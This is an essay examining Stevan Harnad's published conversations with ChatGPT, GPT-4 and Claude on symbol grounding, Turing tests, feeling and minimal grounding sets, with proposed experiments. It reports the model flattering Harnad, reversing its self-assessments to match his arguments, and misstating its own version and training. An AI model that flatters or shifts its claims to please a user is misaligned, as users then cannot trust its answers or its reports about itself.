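# Stevan Harnad's published dialogues with ChatGPT and GPT-4 on grounding and meaning

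## The conversations and the ideas they assume

Stevan Harnad is a cognitive scientist who studies how people learn categories and how their words come to refer to things. In 1990 he named the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of how the symbols inside a system can connect to what they refer to, and not only to other symbols. Since 2023 he has asked ChatGPT that question and many related ones, and he publishes the conversations on his blog, Skywritings. A chatbot suits the question unusually well because it talks fluently about things it has never encountered, such as cats.

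Stevan Harnad is a professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM), an adjunct professor at McGill and professor emeritus at Southampton, according to the notes to an August 2023 podcast interview, reposted under the title *Steven Harnad*. The notes also describe him as an advocate of open access to research and an animal rights activist, and both causes come up in the conversations. Harnad argues that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes, and that nobody, himself included, yet understands how it writes so well without understanding.

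### Words, referents and Turing tests

Harnad calls words that have a *referent*, such as "cat", *content words*. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), the best known of his dialogues, he distinguishes them from function words by testing whether you can point to the referent and interact with it, as you can with a cat but not with an "if". Formal rules fully describe what "if" does, so the grounding problem arises only for content words, which Harnad puts at 95% or more of all words. He also uses "meaning" more strictly than most people do. In his usage, "cat" only refers, while "the cat is on the mat" has a meaning because it can be true or false.

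In a 2023 blog post, *Semantic Ghosts in Syntax*, Harnad writes that people connect the word "cat" to cats because they have learned to recognise a cat when they see one, to tell it apart from a chicken, and to know what to do with each, such as how gently to hug it. This is *direct grounding*, which means learning what a word refers to by sensing and acting on examples.

Suppose someone tries to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words, which the learner must also look up. In *Vector Grounding?*, another post, Harnad calls this the "ungrounded dictionary-go-round". The dictionary does work for a reader who already knows enough of its words. That reader can use *indirect grounding*, which means learning what a word refers to from a description whose words the learner has already grounded.

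Harnad's favourite example is the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with a single horn that vanishes whenever anyone looks at it or points an instrument at it. Nobody could learn this category from examples, but anyone who knows what "horse", "horn" and "vanish" refer to can learn it from one sentence. In *A Socratic Session With ChatGPT4* (2023), Harnad says that a hearer can learn a category from a description only if they already know the referents of the features it mentions.

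He also has his own scale of Turing tests. Alan Turing's 1950 test was a conversation in text. *T2*, Harnad's demanding interpretation of it, requires a verbal capacity that people cannot tell from a person's over a lifetime of exchanges. *T3* requires a robot that talks like a person and also interacts like one with everything its words refer to. *T4*, which comes up less often, also requires the robot's internal processes to match a human's. In a 2025 trial by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes before deciding which of two partners was human, but a system can never complete T2 by fooling enough people.

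In his Chinese Room argument, published in 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined executing by hand a program that passes T2 in Chinese. He would give faultless replies without understanding a word of them. Searle argued that if executing the program does not make him understand Chinese, it does not make a computer understand Chinese either.

### The posts of 2023

Harnad's first posts on ChatGPT were commentaries. *ChatGPT, Language and Symbol Grounding* (12 March 2023) discusses the warnings of the linguist Emily Bender, who calls such systems "stochastic parrots". Harnad agrees with her that ChatGPT is not thinking, but finds no new insight in her explanation of why it isn't. He tentatively suggests that a sentence shares some of the structure of the scene it describes. If so, a huge body of text would contain much structure that ChatGPT's algorithms can exploit, all of it parasitic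 on the grounded words of the people who wrote the text.

The next commentary, *GPT as Syntactic Shadow-Puppetry* (24 April 2023), works through philosophers' definitions of "knowledge", such as belief, true belief and justified true belief. Harnad finds them all circular or approximate. He adds that a knower's words are grounded and that believing something *feels like something*, then dismisses GPT as a "non-starter" because it has only statistics drawn from the words of such knowers. *Semantic Ghosts in Syntax* followed on 16 May, in reply to a headline that credited a new AI system with signs of human reasoning. It is the plainest of the three, written for people who have never heard of symbol grounding, and at the end Harnad complains that GPT has made take-home essay exams impossible for him. It also links to a page of his "chats with GPT" filed under 4 February 2023, so he had probably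 begun talking to the model before he began writing about it.

*Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me* (2023), also from May, borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, a scientist of colour vision who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Harnad points out that Mary can see, even if only in greys, so her words have grounding. Helen Keller, who lost sight and hearing at 19 months, still had touch and the sense of her own movement. Each of them could draw analogies from the senses she had to the ones she lacked, but ChatGPT has no senses to draw on.

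The question-and-answer sessions of the same year read more like an oral exam, with Harnad as the examiner. In the Socratic session, posted on 21 May, Harnad asks the model to define the symbol grounding problem, and it gives a competent definition and credits him with the term. He then asks about T2, T3 and T4. The model cannot explain them and suggests that he consult a more current source. Harnad supplies the definitions and asks it to relate them to grounding, then to his laboratory's work on category learning, and then to categorical perception (in which members of one category come to look more alike, and members of different categories less alike). He next asks, "with no hints from me", what a category is. He calls the answer a good synthesis but corrects its description of features as things that a learner associates with a category. Harnad replies that features distinguish members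 from non-members, and that each feature is itself a category that people can learn and name. From this he draws his third way of learning a category, alongside unsupervised learning and learning with corrective feedback, which is to be told the features by someone who knows them.

Other sessions deal with feeling. They rely on a distinction, named by the philosopher David Chalmers, between the "easy problem" of explaining how and why people can do what they do and the "hard problem" of explaining how and why they feel anything while doing it. The longest of these sessions, *Chatting with ChatGPT-4 About Symbol Grounding, Turing Testing, Zombies, Uncomplementable Categories*, probably also dates from 2023, since the model in it still gives September 2021 as the end of its training data. A zombie here is a being that passes every test a person would pass but feels nothing. Harnad asks whether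 a system that passed T4 could be a zombie, and whether explaining feeling amounts to explaining why people are not zombies. He gets the model to agree that passing T4 would solve the easy problem but not the hard one. Then he asks what room would remain for explaining feeling once science had a complete causal account of everything people do. The model offers four possibilities, including new bridging laws and the interpretation of quantum mechanics, and Harnad calls all four "extremely vague".

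Harnad loses patience with ChatGPT in *Hard Feelings*, a session that appeared in the same month as the Mary post. He repeatedly asks it to state the hard problem without the word "non-physical", which he says means nothing to him. ChatGPT apologises, then uses the word again. Harnad ends the session there because, he says, ChatGPT has started to echo the field's "weasel-words".

### "Language Writ Large", from blog to journal

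On 14 January 2024 Harnad posted the conversation that became the paper *Language Writ Large*. The paper opens with him telling the model that he has two talks to prepare, one that week at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and one the following week at UQAM. The talks would ask whether language models understand (his answer would be no) and, if they don't, how they can perform as they do.

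Before going further, Harnad wrote that the exchange would not help him unless the model could suppress its "overtrained tendency to flatter and agree". He wanted criticism, counterexamples and any relevant information from its training data, and he asked whether he would have to remind it when it "inevitably" slipped back. The model replied that it would be critical and that reminders would help.

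Harnad spends much of what follows preparing to introduce his new hypotheses about the model's performance. He has the model restate the grounding problem, T2 and T3, the hard problem and the Chinese Room, and corrects it as he goes. When he thinks the model may be confusing the hard problem with the problem of knowing whether others feel, he replies that even if an omniscient deity could assure us that a T3 robot feels, we still wouldn't know how or why it does. When the model gives single words a meaning, he returns to the rule that words have referents and propositions have meanings.

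Harnad submitted the text to the preprint server arXiv on 3 February 2024, under a slightly longer title that included the word "Grounding". The journal *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* received it on 3 September, accepted it after review on 20 December, and published it on 12 February 2025 as a "hypothesis and theory" article. Harnad is the only author. The blog labels the other speaker "ChatGPT", though Harnad addresses it as GPT-4. The journal version uses "ChatGPT-4" in the abstract and "GPT-4" before each of the model's turns. The model cannot have been GPT-4o, because OpenAI released that in May 2024, after the arXiv submission.

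Harnad edited the blog dialogue before publishing it in the journal. The journal text has a new introduction, and his own turns include new references, some to works from 2024. He also expanded the ground rules, asking the model to draw on its "statistical and 'alignment' powers" as well as its database. The model's turns in the opening exchanges changed very little. Contractions became full forms ("don't" became "do not"), and one sentence gained a citation of Harnad's 1990 paper. The blog post has also been modified, most recently on 8 February 2025, four days before the paper came out.

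Harnad repeated the request for criticism in later sessions, more and more bluntly. In *Socratic Dialogue with ChatGPT4+ on Cartesian Certainty* he argues that Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" establishes only that a feeling is going on while someone feels it. He tells the model to show that it has understood, then to give critiques and counterexamples without a word of "hyperbolic yea-saying". It raises four objections, about memory, the continuity of the self, neuroscience and ethics. Harnad grants that all four are valid but says they have nothing to do with certainty. In another post on the same page, about a talking robot, he prints an answer that the model gave "after a bit of browbeating by me", so at least one published reply was not the model's first.

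### Later conversations, and a second model

Since March 2023, Harnad has kept the same view of whether these systems understand, but he has come to use them quite differently. Besides debating with ChatGPT, he has used it in his research. In *Simulating a Dictionary with ChatGPT*, he asks it to trace a path of definitions from "cat" to "dog" through WordNet, an electronic dictionary, but the attempt stalls when the model cannot retrieve the WordNet entries. In *Scouting Sound for Meaning*, he asks Anthropic's Claude for the etymology of the Hungarian word for "scout".

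The clearest record of the change is *Hybrid Dialectic*, posted on 28 February 2025. It starts from a talk by the computer scientist Bing Liu, who had concluded that evolution has already encoded most of what an organism needs, so that learning within one lifetime only tunes the last layer. Harnad notices that the philosopher Jerry Fodor had reached much the same conclusion from opposite premises, and asks the model for its "take". He also asks whether he has used the word "obverse" correctly, and the model replies that it is close, but that "inverse" or "opposite" would be clearer. The model objects to Liu's conclusion because infants need to learn a great deal through their senses and movements. Impressed, Harnad asks how much of the answer came from their past chats and how much from the "Big Gulp", his name for the training text. The model replies that it came mostly from the chats.

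Harnad then turns to the model's flattery, which he calls "client-bait". The model's reply opens with an assurance that he is absolutely right, which he leaves in the transcript with a "yech!" beside it. Still, he says the balance between them has become surprisingly productive. He has spent decades promoting open peer commentary and "creative disagreement", so language models seem to him a "personalized godsend". They have also given him a new way of writing, in which he expects the model to follow him without much hedging or explanation. When the model describes the kind of opposition he would want from it, he agrees and wonders whether the idea was its own or his. He ends the session once the replies have deteriorated into clichés.

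By June 2026 Harnad was having one model comment on another. *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (2026) begins with GPT summarising an essay by the writer Ted Chiang, who denies that AI is conscious. GPT sets out T2, T3 and the hard problem unprompted, as parts of "your own framework", whereas in 2023 Harnad had to tell it what T2 was. Harnad agrees with Chiang and adds that humans have not evolved "cheater protections" against a machine that talks, because until now they had never met anything nonhuman with close to human verbal capacity. He then gives the exchange to Claude, with which he says he has been "brain-storming (or brain-washing)" for several years.

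Claude's reply contains the sort of criticism Harnad had been asking for since 2024. It argues that if our instincts about talking machines are unreliable, we have less reason to be confident that the machines feel, but no reason to be confident that they don't. Harnad gives animals the benefit of the doubt because nobody has solved the hard problem, and the same caution would seem to extend, at least weakly, to language models. Harnad answers that his confidence comes from empathy, not argument. As a boy he kept his old candy wrappers and bus transfers in a drawer because he could not bear to treat them as rubbish, and at 17 he redirected that feeling towards animals and became a vegetarian. Claude replies that Harnad has just described this same empathy as unprepared for chatbots.

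Harnad says he is tempted not to contest the point, but then objects that language models "cheat" by using crib notes taken from countless people whose words were grounded. Claude accepts that this rebuttal is stronger than it had allowed for. The rebuttal is a good reason not to count a model's talk about feelings as evidence that it feels, but it doesn't answer Claude's objection to Harnad's certainty that models don't feel.

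## Why Harnad says GPT-4 has no grounding, and what its agreement shows

Harnad's complaint about crib notes assumes that the people who wrote the notes had something the model lacks. His argument for this has hardly changed since 2023. In *Language Writ Large* Harnad spreads it over many exchanges, but it comes down to five steps:

1. A definition explains a word by means of other words, and those words need definitions too.
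2. A description can teach a learner what a word refers to only if the learner has already grounded the content words in it.
3. So a learner can't ground every word by description. The first ones have to come from sensing things and acting on them.
4. GPT-4 learned from text and has never sensed or acted on anything, so it has no directly grounded words.
5. With no grounded words to start from, it can't ground any others by description. It therefore lacks indirect grounding as well as direct grounding.

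Harnad gets GPT-4 to define "abstract", then points out that its definitions are circular and would remain so even at a thousand or ten thousand words. Because a longer definition only adds more words that the learner must already know, he says grounding cannot be "indirect all the way down".

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Its first half follows from the previous two steps, because a learner who needed other words to learn every word could never start. The second half also requires the premise that people learn through the senses whatever they don't learn from words. Harnad states this only in passing, when he corrects GPT-4's mention of "indirect experiences" by saying that there is only direct experience or words. Anyone who thinks people can understand some content words from their use, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested during Harnad's talk at Mila, will want to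 reject this premise.

### Finding out and being told

In *Language Evolution and Direct vs Indirect Symbol Grounding*, Harnad (2023) asks ChatGPT to explain direct grounding. Its answer refers to associations, experiences and mappings, words that Harnad thinks add nothing. He instead describes a toy world in which an agent only has to recognise, name and eat apples, which are red, and oranges, which are orange and need peeling first. The agent has to learn to detect the two colours and respond correctly to each fruit, including by naming it. That is all it takes to ground the two words, and Harnad thinks much the same would be true of a robot that could do this for every content word it knew.

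*Language Writ Large* gives a harder example, in which someone is shipwrecked alone on an island where the only food is mushrooms. The mushrooms vary enormously in colour, shape, texture and smell, and some are toxic, but it isn't obvious which. The castaway has to try them, suffer the consequences, and gradually learn which features go with being edible. An animal or a child too young to speak would have to do the same. They need only enough features to tell edible mushrooms from toxic ones among those they have met so far, not a complete account of edible mushrooms.

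If someone else on the island already knows that the toxic mushrooms have, say, white gills, they could spare the castaway a lot of stomach aches by saying so in one sentence. This works only if the two share a language and the castaway already knows what "white" and "gills" refer to.

The informant could equally be a field guide washed up on the beach or GPT-4, although neither could pick out a mushroom. The learner must have grounded the words for the features, but the teacher need not have, which Harnad calls the *teacher/learner asymmetry*. GPT-4's words depend on the grounding of the people who wrote its training text, just as a field guide's words depend on the grounding of whoever wrote it. In *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me*, Harnad says that ChatGPT is talking about nothing, and that the "aboutness" comes from the heads of the original author and the reader.

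GPT-4 can teach people new words, but the field guide shows that we can't safely infer from this that it knows what the words refer to, as we normally would with a person. Unlike a field guide, though, GPT-4 can answer follow-up questions and extend a description for as long as the reader stays confused. Harnad admits that the asymmetry doesn't explain this ability.

Harnad has two answers to the common objection that nobody can point at an abstraction such as democracy. The first is that a definition of "democracy" will ground the word for anyone who has already grounded the content words in the definition. The second is that people can learn many abstract words directly. In *Minimal Grounding Sets, Universal Grammar, and ChatGPT*, Harnad says that people can point to cases of "fair" and "unfair", even though these words seem further from the senses than "big" and "small". The model offers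 the example of sharing toys equally among children, but treats such words as relying more on language. Harnad replies that learning anything from pointing, with feedback on right and wrong guesses, counts as direct grounding. The learner needs more than one case to work out what the cases have in common. A child who calls an equal division of biscuits "unfair", and is told that it was fair, is learning roughly as the castaway does.

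That seems right, but Harnad doesn't say which features the child learns to detect. It is easy to imagine them for mushrooms, where white gills might be one. But a rigged race and a stingy slice of cake don't look, sound or feel alike, so whatever makes both of them unfair must be much harder to detect with the senses.

### How few words would be enough

If some words have to come from outside the dictionary, how many? Harnad and his colleagues treat this as a problem about graphs. They draw a dictionary as a network in which each content word is a point, with an arrow running from each word to every word it helps to define. Here is an invented dictionary with six content words:

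| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| animal | something alive |
| alive | like an animal |
| stripe | a line |
| line | a stripe |
| zebra | an animal with stripes |
| zebrine | like a zebra |

Function words such as "with" and "like" don't count. No definition uses "zebrine", so we can remove it, and a reader who knows the other words can work out its meaning from its definition. After that, no remaining definition uses "zebra", so we can remove it too. The words left when we can't remove any more this way form the *kernel*, which here is "animal", "alive", "stripe" and "line".

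The kernel contains two loops, and a reader who knows none of these words can follow the definitions around them forever. But a reader who has learned "animal" and "stripe" from actual animals and stripes can learn the other four words from their definitions. One word would not be enough, because the other loop would remain. The *minimal grounding set*, a smallest set of words from which all the others can be defined, therefore has two members. This dictionary has four such sets, since either word from each loop will do. Graph theorists call this a minimum feedback vertex set, a smallest set of points whose removal leaves no loops. Finding one is easy in a dictionary of six words but very hard in one with tens of thousands.

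Harnad puts the minimal grounding set of a real dictionary at about 1,000 words, inside a kernel of about 10% of the dictionary. In the undated session where he discusses fairness, he gives a range of 500 to 1,500, depending on the dictionary. He says about 60% of the kernel is one large tangle, in which you can get from any word to any other by following the arrows. Many tiny tangles surround it, and every minimal grounding set takes words from both. He also bets that the number would stay about the same for a language model used as a "super-dictionary", with definitions as long as the reader wants.

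Harnad warns against concluding that a child learns these thousand words by looking and touching, and then gets everything else by being told. Lexicographers write dictionaries for adults, so a dictionary doesn't record the order in which anyone learned the words. Words deeper in the dictionary do tend mildly to be more frequent and to be learned younger. But children do far more direct learning than the minimum, partly because redundancy makes the result more robust and partly because they learn many categories before they have names for them. Harnad still thinks children's learning could turn out to follow this pattern very roughly, with a lot of redundancy and spread over years of schooling.

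The graph also can't show how the learner grounds the first thousand words. Harnad writes only that the learner must get them "in another way", and gives direct grounding as an example. The sensory half of step 3 therefore needs a separate argument. The graph does show that GPT-4 gains little from the size of its vocabulary. Its training text contains every word of every minimal grounding set, but unless it can ground some of them by other means, it is like a reader who has only the dictionary.

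### Grounded and felt

None of the five steps mentions consciousness. Harnad also believes that it feels like something to understand a sentence or to mean one, but that is a separate claim and needs its own argument. In the June 2023 dialogue, Harnad asks ChatGPT to explain grounding without using the word "experience", because nobody knows what feeling contributes to learning a category. Grounding in this sense is a learner's ability to do something, which other people can test.

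Harnad uses colour to argue that meaning has a felt side. You can tell a colour-blind person many things about green, including which things are green, but not what green looks like. In *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me*, Harnad says that if seeing and understanding didn't feel like anything, meaning would be nothing more than sensorimotor skill. Because they do feel like something, he thinks meaning depends on feeling "first and foremost". On this view, GPT-4 lacks both grounding and feeling, which are separate problems.

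For the second, Harnad relies on Searle's Chinese Room. Searle can take the computer's place because a program is the same whoever executes it. Harnad points out that Searle couldn't take the place of a T3 robot, because sensing and moving are not just steps in a program. The argument therefore leaves open whether a fully grounded robot would feel anything.

In *Feeling, Causing and Explaining*, Harnad (2024) asks ChatGPT what organisms can do with feeling that they could not do without it. ChatGPT answers that pain gives them a subjective motivation to avoid harm. When Harnad asks whether AI isn't evidence against this, ChatGPT agrees that machines can learn to avoid errors without feeling, but still appeals to what "subjective experience" adds. Harnad replies that this is only another name for feeling, so the answer is circular.

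Feeling is also a strange category to learn. The castaway needs toxic mushrooms as well as edible ones to learn the difference, but nobody can sample what it is like to feel nothing. Harnad calls a category with no contrasting cases "uncomplementable", and the title of his long 2023 session on zombies lists such categories among its topics.

### What the model's agreement is worth

GPT-4 accepts the five steps, but in three separate dialogues it accepts the last one only after Harnad corrects it. In June 2023 ChatGPT writes that it has "a kind of indirect grounding". Harnad explains why it can't, and it apologises and agrees that none of its words are grounded. In the undated session the model suggests that the patterns in its training text might amount to a "latent or implicit" grounding, but agrees when Harnad says they don't. In *Language Writ Large* it writes that text-only systems "excel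 in indirect grounding to an extent", and after several rounds of correction it concedes that it lacks the capacity for indirect grounding too.

GPT-4 keeps to its concession only for a while, saying that it can ground words for other people without becoming grounded itself. When Harnad then asks about the teacher/learner asymmetry, it replies that its training "is itself a form of IVG", his abbreviation for indirect verbal grounding. In its next answer, it says that systems like GPT-4 "operate almost entirely within the realm of IVG". At least six answers after the concession contain some version of this claim, and Harnad corrects none of them. Late in the conversation, GPT-4 expands the abbreviation as "Indirect Vicarious Grounding", although Harnad has already told it that there is no such thing as indirect experience.

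Some of this may be loose wording. GPT-4 usually adds that it has no real understanding, and Harnad is also imprecise when he says that dictionary definitions are "all IVG", since on his own account they ground nothing for a reader who knows none of the words. But step 5 depends on the difference between producing descriptions and having words grounded by them, and GPT-4's replies confuse the two as soon as Harnad stops insisting on the difference.

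Harnad's questions often contain the answers he wants. He asks whether a definition is grounded if all its content words are, and adds "Hint: Yes". He asks whether anything in the training text could help a model break out of the circle of definitions, says that he thinks not, and tells GPT-4 to reply critically. It replies that nothing could. Disagreement would have been more surprising, particularly since GPT-4 had already said, before he gave any argument, that his view "aligns with current perspectives" and that GPT-4 itself lacks conscious comprehension.

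Harnad knows that training produces statements like these. In the undated session he refers to the model's "trained formulas about being an unconscious AI", and in the next sentence tells it that it is one. He thinks that the formula is true and that the model repeats it because of its training. He may be right about both, but if training explains the repetition, the repetition is not evidence that the formula is true. In the same session he objects when the model *underrates* itself. It says that it lacks people's flexible use of context and cannot state the grammatical rules behind its own output. Harnad replies that it is highly sensitive to context and can describe any rule that words can describe. The model then revises both claims. So GPT-4 will rate itself higher as readily as lower, depending on which way Harnad argues.

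It is also unreliable about simpler facts. In that session it says it is based on GPT-4, and later that it is based on GPT-3 and has 175 billion parameters. In June 2023 it tells Harnad that its training included judging whether one sentence follows another, which is how Google trained BERT, a different language model. Since it can get its own version and training wrong, its answers about whether it has grounding are weak evidence.

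Giving way isn't always a fault. Harnad was arguably right in most of these exchanges, and a system that yielded only to good arguments would have yielded too. To find out whether GPT-4 is such a system, someone would have to argue just as firmly that it *does* have indirect grounding, and see whether it agreed. Harnad doesn't try this, but the June 2023 dialogue comes close by accident. In it he says that the words in a definition must already be grounded for both the speaker and the hearer. ChatGPT accepts this and explains how it works, using the example of a speaker who knows what a zebra is. By the time of *Language Writ Large*, Harnad has dropped the requirement for teachers such as textbooks and GPT. He may have had only human speakers in mind in 2023. Even so, ChatGPT didn't mention that it was itself the best counterexample, since it was explaining zebras to him at the time.

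Harnad has a good reply to all this, which is that his argument doesn't depend on the model's agreement. If you delete everything GPT-4 says, the five steps remain, and whether they hold depends on their premises. He uses the dialogue to explain the steps to an audience, and he sent the transcript to his listeners at Mila for that purpose. He also doesn't treat the model's statements as evidence. In August 2024 he told ChatGPT that all it has to go by about feeling is the "ambient chatter" in its database.

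The reply works, but it means that the conversations haven't tested the argument. Harnad asked for criticism, and a good critic would have started by asking why step 3 treats experience and words as the only two ways to learn what a word refers to. That objection never appears in GPT-4's replies. Their most useful contribution is a recurring mistake, the idea that a system trained on descriptions must be indirectly grounded by them. Human readers probably make the same mistake, and Harnad's correction of it is the clearest statement of step 5 in the paper.

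## Harnad's hunches about why GPT-4 performs so well without grounding

If GPT-4's words are not grounded even indirectly, something else has to explain why it talks so well, and Harnad suggests that language itself helps. What people write contains regularities too large to notice in a page or a book, but a model trained on an enormous corpus can pick them up. These regularities keep its output close to what a sensible person might say. Harnad calls them "benign biases" and presents his ideas about them as hunches. He doesn't think the way OpenAI built GPT-4 explains its performance, since people know roughly how it learned to predict words from a vast amount of text and were still surprised by what it can do.

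All the hunches are his own. Late in the dialogue he tells GPT-4 that, judging by its repetitiveness, it has no hunches to add. The paper's abstract lists six biases. The summary at the end lists nine factors, and Harnad says only that some of them might be helping:

| Factor | The idea | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional iconicity | A huge body of statements resembles what it is about | Conjectured mechanism |
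| Ordinary grammar and style | Text follows rules that a model can learn from examples | Conjectured mechanism |
| Minimal grounding sets | A small set of words can define all the others | Restatement |
| Categorical perception | Learning categories reshapes a network's internal states | Conjectured mechanism |
| Mirroring | People's abilities to produce and understand language match | Conjectured mechanism |
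| Indirect grounding on top of direct | Once some words are grounded, descriptions can ground the rest | Restatement |
| Feature detectors and feature descriptions | People can both detect a category's features and name them | Restatement |
| Dependence of T2 on T3 | Verbal capacity rests on sensing and acting | Restatement |
| Chomsky's "laws of thought" | People don't write what they can't think | Conjectured mechanism |

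Harnad did not do the sorting in the last column. The restatements come from his theory of how people ground words, and they do more to show why GPT-4's performance is puzzling than to explain it. For instance, if verbal capacity depends on sensing and acting, GPT-4 should talk badly.

Grammar is the least controversial of the mechanisms Harnad conjectures. GPT-4 writes grammatically because most of its training text is grammatical, and Harnad points out that if enough people wrote "between you and I", it would write that too. He bases his other hunches on this one. In each case, GPT-4 learns what people do and don't say without anyone telling it the rule.

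### How text could resemble the world

Propositional iconicity is Harnad's conjecture that language bears some resemblance to what it describes at the scale of a training corpus, in the pattern of everything people say. Individual words and sentences don't have this resemblance. The word "cat" doesn't resemble a cat the way a portrait resembles its sitter. People can mime a cat on a mat, but "unfair" would be very hard to mime, and Harnad thinks language would be impossible if words had to look like their referents.

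In *Semantic Ghosts in Syntax*, Harnad describes a world that contains only cats, mats, chickens and roads. A trivial program could answer questions about what is on the mat or who is crossing the road, and he asks the reader to imagine such a program scaled up to whatever people have written about.

An invented example shows how a corpus could have a shape that none of its individual sentences has. Suppose a railway line has five stations and the corpus consists of sentences like "Alder is next to Birch" and "Birch is next to Cedar". Someone who has never seen a station could draw a dot for each name, join the names that share a sentence, and get a line of five dots in the right order. A model that had picked up this pattern would be unlikely to write that the train goes straight from the first station to the last.

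The same drawing would also fit five beads on a string, and nothing in it picks out an actual station. This helps with an apparent conflict in Harnad's position. He says that if words were iconic there would be no grounding problem, because resemblance would link them to their objects, yet an iconic corpus doesn't ground anything. His answer is that grounding the word "cat" means being able to do things with cats, which no amount of structure in the text provides. A portrait leads to its sitter only for someone who can look at both, and the model has only the text.

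In the undated session, Harnad concedes that this latent iconicity gives GPT "very little meaning, but not zero". This is odd, because on his own account meaning must be both grounded and felt, and GPT's words are neither, so they should have no meaning at all.

It also isn't clear what the text is supposed to resemble. In *Semantic Ghosts in Syntax* it is the structure of what speakers and hearers are thinking, but in the later session it is the states of affairs they describe. These differ when people are wrong or are writing about imaginary things. Harnad doesn't object when GPT-4 loosens the idea further by counting any pattern that reliably accompanies a kind of content as "iconic", although by that standard smoke would be an icon of fire.

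If the resemblance is to the world, researchers could look for it by comparing a model trained only on text with a network trained only on images, without captions or labels, since those would introduce language. They would measure how close the text model's internal states are for each pair of a few hundred everyday nouns, then do the same in the image network with photographs of the things they name. If Harnad is right, pairs that are close in one network should tend to be close in the other, and the match should improve as the text model is trained on more text. A good match would still leave open whether both networks reflect the world or only what people like to write about and photograph.

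The experiment would also need a model trained on the same sentences with the words in each sentence shuffled. Shuffling preserves which words occur together but loses what the sentence states, so "the cat is on the mat" and "the mat is on the cat" become indistinguishable. If the match survived, text would resemble the world in some way, but the resemblance would not depend on propositions.

### Producing and understanding

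Harnad's clearest example of mirroring is speech. People hear a boundary between "ba" and "da" and keep to the same boundary when they speak. Colour is different, because people see colours but their bodies can't produce them at will. He connects mirroring with mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal does something and when it watches another do it.

Harnad says that when two people talk, what the speaker means and what the hearer understands stay aligned because both people have grounded the words. He asks GPT-4 what happens when it is one of the two, and whether mirroring might be another benign bias. GPT-4 replies that it reflects the style and content of its users and its training text. Harnad never says what he thinks the bias is, so this is the vaguest of his hunches.

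One possible explanation is that people write to be understood and tend to drop sentences they couldn't follow themselves. Training text has therefore already passed a test of comprehension, which helps a model that imitates it. There is also a more literal kind of mirroring, since a GPT model runs the user's words and its own through the same network. To test whether that helps, someone could train a second model of the same total size on the same text, with separate networks for reading and writing.

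### Categories inside a network

The hunch about categorical perception has the most research behind it. In a rainbow, for example, two greens look more alike than a green and a blue, even when the physical difference is the same size. Harnad attributes this to innate colour detectors, since it happens whether or not a language has separate words for green and blue. But he says learning can produce a much weaker effect of the same kind, for instance when people learn to tell cancerous cells from healthy ones.

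An example with invented numbers illustrates the measurement. Two edible mushrooms have brown gills and two toxic ones have white gills, and each pair has one large and one small mushroom. Before learning, a difference in gill colour counts for 3 units of distance and a difference in size for 4. Learning which mushrooms are toxic increases the gill distance to 4 and reduces the size distance to 3.

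| Pair | Distance before learning | Distance after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both edible, different sizes | 4 | 3 |
| Both toxic, different sizes | 4 | 3 |
| One edible, one toxic, same size | 3 | 4 |
| One edible, one toxic, different sizes | 5 | 5 |
| Average within a category | 4 | 3 |
| Average between categories | 4 | 4.5 |

Before learning, the average distances between mushrooms don't depend on category. Afterwards, members of the same category are closer together and members of different categories are further apart. Learning changes only how much weight each feature gets, and the mushrooms themselves stay the same.

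Harnad's evidence for the effect in people is *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* (Pérez-Gay Juárez and colleagues, 2018). He says researchers test how well people can tell pairs of examples apart before and after they learn a difficult category. He calls the change very subtle but significant, and says it appears in physiological measurements as well as in perception. In a 2017 report by Pérez-Gay and colleagues, people learned by trial and error, with feedback, to categorize images made up of small black-and-white patches. Some patches went with the category, while others varied at random. After learning, images from different categories looked more different, but images from the same category looked more alike only in some cases.

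Thériault, Pérez-Gay, Harnad and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, looked for the same change in a simple network. The network first learned to reconstruct incomplete inputs without any information about categories, much as people become familiar with things by seeing them often. It then learned from corrections to name each input's category. The researchers compared the distances between the network's internal states after the first stage with those after the second.

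In one of their simulations, the inputs were lists of 10 to 100 two-valued features, and the network trained on 1,500 examples until it was 99% accurate. When most features were relevant to the category, the second stage changed little because the categories were already far apart. With fewer relevant features, learning separated the categories more and compressed each of them. With very few, compression was so strong that all distances shrank and the separation weakened but didn't disappear. So this network needed the effect most when the category was hard to learn, which fits what Harnad says about people.

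In *Categorical Perception*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020) found that in deeper networks the effect was almost absent from the first layers and strong in the last.

None of these studies tested GPT-4. Their networks learned to sort inputs into categories, while GPT-4 learned mainly to predict the next word. Harnad asks whether the effect might carry over to categories that a model learns only from descriptions. This is somewhat plausible because predicting a word is a kind of classification, with the vocabulary as the categories. But learning to predict words would separate contexts that call for different next words, and these need not match categories like cats and dogs.

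*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, provides more direct evidence. Cacioli put numbers into ordinary sentences and measured the distances between the internal states that different numbers produced in each of six fairly small language models. In all six, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average step nearby. There was no such jump around 15, where the number of digits doesn't change. The effect was several times stronger at 100.

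That supports the general idea that a model trained on text can have this kind of geometry, but it is weaker support for Harnad's version, in which a model acquires the effect by learning categories through words. Cacioli also tested temperatures, with the boundary between cold and hot at about 22°C, and found no effect in any model, even though "hot" and "cold" are the kind of categories that people describe to one another. The boundary at 10 comes from how people write numbers, and only two of the six models could reliably sort numbers into one-digit and two-digit ones when asked. The effect at 10 looks more like the rainbow, where the boundary depends on how the input arrives, than like learning to recognise cancerous cells.

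The temperature test is not decisive. A single boundary is crude, because 30°C is cool for bathwater but hot for weather. The temperatures also ran from −20 to 100, so the numerals varied in length, which could have hidden a small effect.

For Harnad's hunch to hold, the effect must also improve what the model says. Cacioli found that five of the six models were more confident about which of two numbers was larger when the pair straddled the boundary. But in the one model whose internal states Cacioli altered directly, changing an early layer affected confidence a lot, while changing the later layers, where the categories were most clearly separated, affected it very little. The clearest separation may therefore have little effect on what the model says.

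A better test would use new categories that a model can learn only from descriptions. Researchers could invent two kinds of animal, train an open model on text that describes them, and measure the distances between examples before and after training. If the categories moved apart, researchers could undo the separation and see whether the model's answers got worse.

### What people can't think

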